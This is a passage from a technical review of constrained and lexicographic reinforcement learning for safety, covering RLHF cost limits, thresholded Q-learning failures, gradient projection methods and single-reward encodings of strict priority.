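Later methods try to control more than the mean. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR to reduce toxic output. Chittepu and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of the reference model it starts from. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

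Their training uses a looser requirement. It adds up the improvements over all quantiles, ignores any quantile where the new model is worse, and requires the total to reach a threshold κ. Improvements at some quantiles can therefore compensate for deteriorations at others. Suppose the reference model's harm score is always 5, and the new model's is 0 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the new model passes if κ is 4, although its worst tenth is more harmful than before. Chittepu and colleagues say that their guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse, and that such deteriorations usually approach zero by the end of training.

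They tested several weightings of the quantiles on a model with 3 billion parameters, with three training runs for each:

| Method | Responses that the cost model judged safe |
| --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Equal weight on all quantiles | 92% |
| Weight near one quantile (value at risk) | 88% |
| Weight on the upper quantiles (CVaR) | 97% |

The CVaR version had lower costs in the tail than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, and the reward model rated its responses as less helpful more than half the time. The comparison with equal weights is more informative because both versions use the same algorithm. However, the result for equal weights varied by about 5 percentage points between runs, and the value-at-risk result by about 10.

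On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues return to the original limit on every response with SafeDPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of responses. If annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two labels, as *BSO* (2026) explains. The safe response is then preferred in every pair of one safe and one unsafe response, however much more helpful the unsafe one was. This gives safety strict priority over helpfulness in the training data, but the trained model may still produce unsafe responses.

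The limit on the mean is still widely used. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained objective for RLHF, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies it during text generation, without retraining the model.

### Separate limits for sub-groups

The firm can also limit the mean of each sub-group, which is stricter than limiting the overall mean but looser than limiting every case. Suppose exposure averages 0.5 on the day shift and 4.5 on the night shift, and 10% of the staff work nights. The overall average is 0.9, which meets a limit of 1, but the night shift exceeds that limit when it applies to each shift separately. An adjustable penalty can enforce such limits with one multiplier per group. Ramirez and colleagues mention earlier work that imposed fairness constraints on 100 sub-groups this way.

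Separate limits on each group's average catch only violations concentrated in one of the groups. If every shift has an exposure of 0 on 90% of days and 9 on the rest, each shift averages 0.9 and passes. Averaging over smaller groups catches more violations, and with one case per group the rule becomes a limit on every case.

But smaller groups also have less data. If the firm divides 4,000 observations with that pattern among 100 groups, each group has 40, and the standard error of its average is about 0.43. An observed average of 0.9 is weak evidence that the group's true average is below 1. With so many groups, some are also likely to pass by luck.

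### Limits met in training and broken on new data

An average can also meet its limit in training by chance. Suppose a developer compares 20 candidate models, each with a true mean cost of 1.1, and each sample average has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any one candidate has a 16% chance of appearing to meet a limit of 1, but the chance that at least one does is 97%. If the developer picks a candidate that passes, its training average will meet the limit even though its true mean exceeds it.

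Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by holding back some of the prompts. They train on the rest under a stricter limit, then use the held-back prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost:

sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation) / √n,

where n is the number of held-back prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model. In the example above, a 95% bound on fresh data would let the chosen candidate through only about 0.4% of the time. The developer can't keep retraining and retesting on the same held-back prompts, though, because the problem of picking a lucky candidate would return.

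In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit on a large separate dataset. Thirty successes are barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%.

Chittepu and colleagues (2025) also compared their method with Safe RLHF at five limits on the mean cost: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. It met all five on new data, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran each comparison only once, and the results don't show whether Safe RLHF met those two limits on its training prompts.

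The guarantee covers only the mean, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. It also applies only if people use the model with the same mix of prompts as in the test. At the plant, if the share of staff on the night shift rises from 10% to 15%, average exposure rises from 0.9 to 1.1, although neither shift has become more hazardous. If each shift had met the limit separately, no change in their sizes could raise the average above it. For a language model, the mix may change because users look for prompts that get past its safeguards, so prompts that were too rare to affect the average in testing can become common.

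## How do reinforcement-learning agents handle ranked objectives?

Most methods give the agent a separate estimate for each objective. At every step, the agent drops the actions that do worse on the first objective, compares the rest on the second, and continues down the ranking. This applies the sequential method for lexicographic problems to one decision at a time. The method works for a single choice, but over a series of choices the agent can exceed a limit it could have met, or never finish its task.

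### Reward, policy and value

A reinforcement-learning agent uses the rewards it receives to learn, by trial and error, which policy to follow in a Markov decision process. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a policy, and a Q-value gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

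Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the Q-values of the best policy. When an action takes the agent from s to s′ with reward r, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)),

where α is a learning rate and the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. The update assumes that the best way to continue from s′ does not depend on how the agent got there.

When objectives are ranked, each has its own reward and Q-values, and the agent faces two difficulties. First, later decisions affect what an early action can achieve on the first objective. Second, learned estimates contain errors and almost never tie, so under a strict comparison the second objective almost never affects the choice of action. Treating estimates within a tolerance as equal restores most of the ties, as it does with measurement error at the plant.

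### Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed the earliest of these algorithms in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it along with a later variant. Every objective except the last has a threshold τᵢ, above which further gains don't count. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal definition, which amounts to these steps:

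1. Cut off each action's value on the first objective at the threshold, giving min(τ₁, Q₁).
2. Keep the actions with the highest cut-off value. If several reach the threshold, they tie and all stay. If none does, only the best stays.
3. Repeat with the next objective, using only the actions that are left. The last objective has no threshold, so the agent takes the best remaining action.
4. When updating an objective's Q-values, take the maximum only over actions that the higher objectives have left.

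Suppose the plant runs for two days, the agent picks setting A, B or C each day, and total exposure must not exceed 2.0. The best permitted plan is B on both days, with an exposure of 2.0 and a profit of 28.

On day 2, all three settings have an exposure below 2.0, so they tie on the first objective and C wins on profit. On day 1, the agent therefore expects to pick C next, whatever it does first. The two-day totals would be 2.4, 2.6 and 3.2, so it picks A, which gives the lowest total but still exceeds the limit by 20%. This happens because the state doesn't record how much of the two-day allowance the agent has already used, so the agent applies the full allowance again on day 2.

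Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and co-authors with first showing that the algorithm fails when the first objective gives rewards before the end of an episode. Vamplew and co-authors also found that the algorithm does much better than a weighted sum when most of the good solutions are unsupported points.

The 1998 version also distorts the estimates, because it stores the cut-off values and uses them in later updates. In the example, it would record C's exposure on day 2 as 2.0 instead of 1.6, making the total for A followed by C 2.8. Li and Czarnecki store the full values. They also replace the fixed threshold with a slack, so that an action is acceptable if its value is within a set distance of the best value in that state.

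### Waiting for ever

Tercan and Prabhu found a second failure, in tasks where reaching a goal takes priority over the route taken. They demonstrate it with a maze in which the first objective is to reach the goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles.

In a maze of this kind, the goal might be two moves away through a bad tile, or four moves away by a route around it. If reaching the goal earns 1 on the first objective and γ is 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. If the agent first walks into a wall, which leaves it where it is, and then takes the direct route, the result is worth 0.81.

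| Rule for the first objective | Actions it accepts at the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 1 | Direct route | The agent crosses the bad tile |
| Threshold of 0.729 | All three | The agent may never leave |
| Slack of 0.171 | All three | The agent may never leave |

Waiting at the wall incurs no penalty on the second objective, so it ties with the detour. Because the goal stays within reach, the agent can choose to wait at every step. Without discounting, every action is worth 1 and the same problem arises. Any slack large enough to permit the detour also permits waiting.

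The algorithm worked in an earlier test by Vamplew and co-authors because their second objective was to finish quickly, so waiting was penalised. A designer could add a small penalty for each step here too, but that would change the second objective, and the designer would then have to weight that penalty against the bad tiles.

### Putting the past into the state

The two-day failure disappears if the state includes the exposure so far. After B on day 1, the agent has 1.0 of exposure left, so it can choose A or B on day 2 and picks B because it is more profitable. After A it has 1.2 left and again picks B. After C it has 0.4 left, which is too little for any setting. The agent therefore chooses B on both days, which is the best permitted plan.

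Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that this works for any score of the total rewards, provided that the value function depends on the current state, the rewards accumulated so far and the number of steps left. The drawback is the number of states, since a plant that records exposure to one decimal place could have thousands of different running totals over a year. Their algorithm rounds the totals down to a grid, and they bound the resulting error for smooth scores and a fixed number of objectives. A hard limit isn't smooth, since a total of 2.00 is acceptable and 2.01 is not. The algorithm still runs with a hard limit, but without the worst-case bound on the error.

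Some objectives need less memory. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives first priority to minimising the largest cost at any step of a route, so the only cost history the state needs is the largest cost so far. Its algorithm solves one objective at a time and passes only the actions within a small slack of the best to the next objective. The algorithm is a planning method, so it needs the probabilities of moving between states in advance.

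### Strict priority with a small tolerance

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) drop the thresholds and aim for strict priority between expected returns. Their value-based algorithm keeps the actions within a tolerance τ of the best on the first objective. From these, it keeps the actions within τ of the best remaining action on the second objective, and finally picks at random from those left. It also takes random actions with a probability that falls towards zero.

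They prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions in the same state.

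As printed, the last condition rules out exact ties, because a tie would make the smallest difference zero. But without ties, the first objective alone would determine every choice. The proof still works if the condition covers only differences above zero, which must be what Skalse and colleagues intend. They acknowledge that the condition is strong, because one usually can't know the smallest difference before solving the problem.

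For any other tolerance τ, the guarantee is weaker. In the limit, the policy's return on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ) below the lexicographic optimum, and the same bound holds for the second. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the loss can be 100 times the tolerance. For example, if one action earns 0.01 more than another at every step and the tolerance is 0.01, the agent may choose the worse action every time and lose a total of 1 in discounted return.

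No such bound holds for the third objective. A looser tolerance on the first objective may admit an action that is slightly better on the second but disastrous on the third. Shrinking the tolerance quickly during training doesn't solve this, because if the tolerance falls faster than the errors in the estimates, the agent will start to treat tied actions as different.

Wray and co-authors had earlier proved that a planning algorithm with slacks converges. Tercan and Prabhu make a related criticism of this work, arguing that the slacks that satisfy the proof are generally too tight to express what a user wants.

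Strict priority suits the plant if the limit applies to each day and the first reward is the negative of that day's violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) similarly ranks an agent's objectives, with norm violations first and ordinary reward last. Each violation counts as −1, so the agent minimises the expected number of violations. A smaller chance of breaking one norm can therefore make up for a larger chance of breaking another.

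### Training the policy directly

Comparing Q-values requires a list of possible actions, which a robot with continuous controls doesn't have. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters of the policy, usually a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return.

Skalse and colleagues combine this with the sequential method for lexicographic problems. When training on one objective, they require every higher-ranked one to stay within a tolerance of the level it has already reached, and they enforce each constraint with an adjustable multiplier. The algorithm trains on all the objectives at once but uses faster learning rates for the higher-ranked ones, so that each has practically settled relative to those below it.

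The method provably inherits the guarantee of the single-objective algorithm it builds on. If that algorithm finds a local or global optimum, the lexicographic version finds a lexicographic optimum of the same kind, up to an error that depends on how well the networks can represent the policy and its values. For a version based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, the optimum is global and the error vanishes as two-layer networks become infinitely wide. The proof requires the ratios between the learning rates to approach zero, so the guarantee applies only in the limit of very long training.

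Skalse and colleagues' algorithm finds the lowest penalty it can achieve, so the user doesn't have to set a limit, as they would with a constrained method. Skalse and colleagues recommend it when the designer wants a policy that is as safe as possible but doesn't know what level of safety is attainable.

### Comparison with constrained methods

"Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning" compares one value-based algorithm (LDQN) and two policy-based ones (LA2C and LPPO) with three constrained methods, using ten runs of each algorithm in each environment. Of the constrained methods, RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps both reward and cost within given ranges, and VaR_AC keeps the cost below a limit with a probability of at least 95%.

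| Environment | Cost limit for constrained methods | Lexicographic methods | Constrained methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pole on a cart that must stay in a safe region | 10 | All fairly safe; LDQN earned the most reward among the safer algorithms, LA2C and LPPO the least | RCPO and AproPO fairly safe, VaR_AC not |
| Crossing a grid with unsafe squares | 5 | LDQN safest but earned nothing; LA2C and LPPO earned the most | RCPO and VaR_AC about as safe as LA2C and LPPO; AproPO less safe |
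| Driving through a busy junction | 1 | About as many collisions as a random driver; LA2C among the highest rewards | About as many collisions; RCPO among the highest rewards |

Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms generally compare favourably. The comparison isn't quite fair to the constrained methods, though, because they were allowed to incur costs up to the limit, while the lexicographic methods' objective was to eliminate cost entirely. On the cart, LA2C and LPPO earned less reward as a result.

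LDQN may have earned nothing on the grid because it correctly followed strict priority, rather than because it failed to learn. The environment moves the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, so passing near unsafe squares always carries some risk. If staying away from them gives the lowest expected cost, strict priority requires the agent to stay away, for the same reason that a firm giving strict priority to minimising the chance of a violation builds nothing.

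At the junction, none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. This is the wrong way for a car to fail, because a designer who puts safety first would presumably want it to stop. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training, only in the policy they eventually reach.

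### Projecting the updates

Another approach is to change each update so that it can't harm a higher-ranked objective. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the first objective improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the second improves fastest in the direction (−3, 4). Following the second direction would make the first objective worse. Removing the harmful part, (−3, 0), leaves (0, 4), which improves the second objective and, to a first approximation, leaves the first unchanged.

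But training takes steps of finite size, so if the first objective curves downwards, even a step along (0, 4) lowers it slightly. Tercan and Prabhu therefore tilt the direction towards the higher objective by a chosen angle. With an angle of 2 degrees, the update in the example becomes about (0.14, 3.89). Their algorithm works on the highest objective that hasn't reached its threshold and stops if it can't find a safe direction. They prove that if the objectives are concave and smooth, small enough steps improve that objective without lowering the ones above it.

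The algorithm learned to solve both kinds of maze that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve, though not reliably. A policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes emerged in 7 of 10 runs when the first objective was to avoid bad tiles, and in 4 of 10 when it was to reach the goal. In a third task, finding a fruit with the right nutrients in a tree, both projection without the tilt and thresholded Q-learning failed.

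Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LPPG-RL*, choose the direction d closest to the gradient of the lowest objective, g_M, that doesn't reduce any of the higher ones:

minimise ‖d − g_M‖² subject to gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every objective i.

With several objectives, removing the harmful parts one after another may not give the closest direction, because fixing one conflict can create another. Dykstra's algorithm keeps track of what each correction removed and converges to the closest direction. With one goal in the task, it took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver tested, but it had no advantage with 100 goals.

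An update direction that doesn't harm the higher objectives may not improve them either. Before each update, Qiu and colleagues therefore pick a number N at random and ignore every objective ranked below the Nth. They call this subproblem exploration. When N is 1, the agent trains only on the first objective. They prove convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum if the steps are small enough. They also derive a lower bound on how much each update improves each objective, but this bound can be negative, so it doesn't rule out a decline.

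Qiu and colleagues compared the method with Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm (LPA) and Skalse and colleagues' LPPO. The agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle, reach a green goal and then reach a red one, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps, with an asterisk where they judged that the agent had failed the task.

| Algorithm | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | Green goal | Red goal |
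| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246* |
| LPPO | 100 | −10* | 753 | 382* |
| LPPG without subproblem exploration | 98 | 0 | 199* | 604 |
| LPPG | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full method completed all four tasks, both with the original ranking and with the goals' priorities swapped. It was also the only one to avoid the obstacle in a version with a single goal. Without subproblem exploration, the agent did better on the red goal than on the higher-priority green one, so projection alone did not enforce the ranking. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the agent gathering its experience near the red goal, which made its estimates for the green one unreliable.

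In a lexicographic comparison of returns, LPPO ranks first because it has the highest score for staying on the map, 100. LPA also ranks above LPPG, with 98 against 96, and it scored higher on the green goal. The results therefore don't show that LPPG is better at strict priority. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lost points on the first task to leftover random exploration. Their verdict depends on treating each task as pass or fail, which is a sensible way to judge the agent but differs from the rule in their definition. All the tests took place in one simple two-dimensional environment.

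### How much an agent loses while learning

Convergence proofs say nothing about how long learning takes. Regret measures this as the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, present what they describe as the first multi-objective algorithm with a proven bound on regret. For each objective i, the regret over K episodes is at most of the order of

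Λᵢ(λ) × √(d²H⁴K),

ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and Λᵢ(λ) depends on how sharply the objectives conflict.

Since the total grows with √K, the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by four. The result assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features. If they are only approximately linear, with an error of ε, Xue and colleagues add a term proportional to εdH²K, so the bound on the average loss no longer shrinks to zero as K grows.

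Work on bandits, in which the agent repeatedly faces the same choice, has produced sharper results. *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits* (Xue, 2025) gives an algorithm for infinitely many options and proves that no other can improve on how its regret grows with time or with the conflict between objectives. The algorithm must be given the measure of conflict in advance. A version for two objectives doesn't require this, but has higher regret. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows that lower-ranked objectives can even help, with an algorithm that does better than the known limit for a single objective by using the rewards from all the objectives at once.

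### Can a single reward express a strict priority?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could be enough to produce the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that the reward can't be a single number and should have a separate component for each objective. Skalse and colleagues (2022) similarly write that there is generally no straightforward way to encode strict priorities in a single reward without sometimes giving the agent an incentive to put a less important objective first.

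A single reward can encode a strict priority between two objectives if it only has to make the right policies score highest, the environment has finitely many states and actions, and both objectives have the same discount factor, below 1. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and the expected returns of every other policy are weighted averages of theirs. As with a finite list of designs, the best policies under the reward M × r₁ + r₂, where r₁ is the reward for the higher-priority objective and r₂ the reward for the other, are therefore exactly the lexicographic optima once M is large enough.

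But M can be enormous, and the designer has to know the environment to calculate it. If one route earns 10 less than another but lowers the chance of a violation by one in a million, M must exceed 10 million for the agent to prefer it. The agent then has to estimate very large numbers precisely enough for the second objective to affect its choices.

A single-number reward cannot rank every policy correctly under strict priority, even for a single decision, because maximising expected reward always satisfies the continuity axiom, which strict priority breaks. Suppose the firm can choose between B, C and shutting the plant for the day, which brings no profit and no violation. With priority on violations, shutting is better than any policy that sometimes picks C and otherwise B. But with a penalty of 1,000 per unit of violation, B scores 14, C scores −570 and shutting scores 0, so picking C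 2% of the time and B otherwise has a higher expected reward than shutting. With a larger penalty, this still happens when the chance of picking C is small enough.

Like strict priority, a preference for balance can cause trouble. Peng, Tian and Fain describe a taxi that can end its shift with three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. The balanced outcome is an unsupported point, so no fixed weights on the two kinds of ride select it. A single reward can still produce it if the state records the rides so far and the taxi gets its whole reward at the end of the shift. Adding history to the state doesn't help with strict priority in the same way, because the example with B, C and shutting has no history to record.

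### Multiplying scores and cancelling them

A designer who wants to keep a single reward can multiply the scores instead of adding them. Suppose a language model's responses receive scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety. If the reward is the product of the two, a response with a safety score of zero gets zero reward, however helpful it is. The same happens with a geometric mean, or with a checklist that sets the total to zero when a required item fails.

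This blocks compensation within a response, but training maximises the average over many responses. Suppose one way of answering has a helpfulness of 1 but is completely unsafe 30% of the time, and another has a helpfulness of 0.6 and is always safe. The first averages 0.7 and the second 0.6, so training favours the first, as it would at any risk below 40%. An unsafe response scores zero at worst, the same as a safe but useless one. A further penalty for unsafe responses lowers the acceptable risk, but never to zero. At a risk of 1%, the penalty must be above 39 for training to favour the always-safe answers.

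The result also depends on whether the designer multiplies the scores before or after averaging them. Suppose half of a model's responses score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The average scores are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25, even though the product for each response is zero. Peng, Tian and Fain warn about this gap, so they maximise the expected score of individual episodes.

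When rewards arrive over several steps, multiplying the totals makes the best action depend on the rewards already earned. In their example, an agent can choose future rewards of (1, 1) or (10, 0). The first has the larger product, 1 against 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second choice has the larger product, 100 against 11. Multiplying at each step and adding the results avoids this dependence but can make the objective useless for comparing plans. In the taxi example, every ride earns a reward in only one neighbourhood, so every product would be zero and all plans would tie.

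Checklists can also fail to express the priority their designers intended. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist with five primary items, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary ones. It calls its reward lexicographic and says the primary items must come first. But its formula sets the reward to the number of primary passes if there are at least four, and otherwise to the number of passes on the whole list. An idea that passes three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while an idea that passes all five primary items scores only 5.

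If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, an idea that passes three primary items and all four secondary ones gets 7, while an idea that passes all five primary items gets 5, whatever its secondary scores. Under this formula, some ideas therefore score higher by failing primary items. The secondary items also stop counting once an idea passes every primary item, which is when a lexicographic rule would start to use them.

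Giving each primary item a weight of 5 and each secondary item a weight of 1 would rank individual ideas correctly, because four secondary passes can't outweigh one primary pass. The first idea would then get 19 and the second at least 25. But averaging the scores would still let secondary passes on some ideas compensate for primary failures on others. A model that always passes the secondary items but fails one primary item in every tenth idea would average 28.5, more than a model that passes every primary item and none of the secondary ones.
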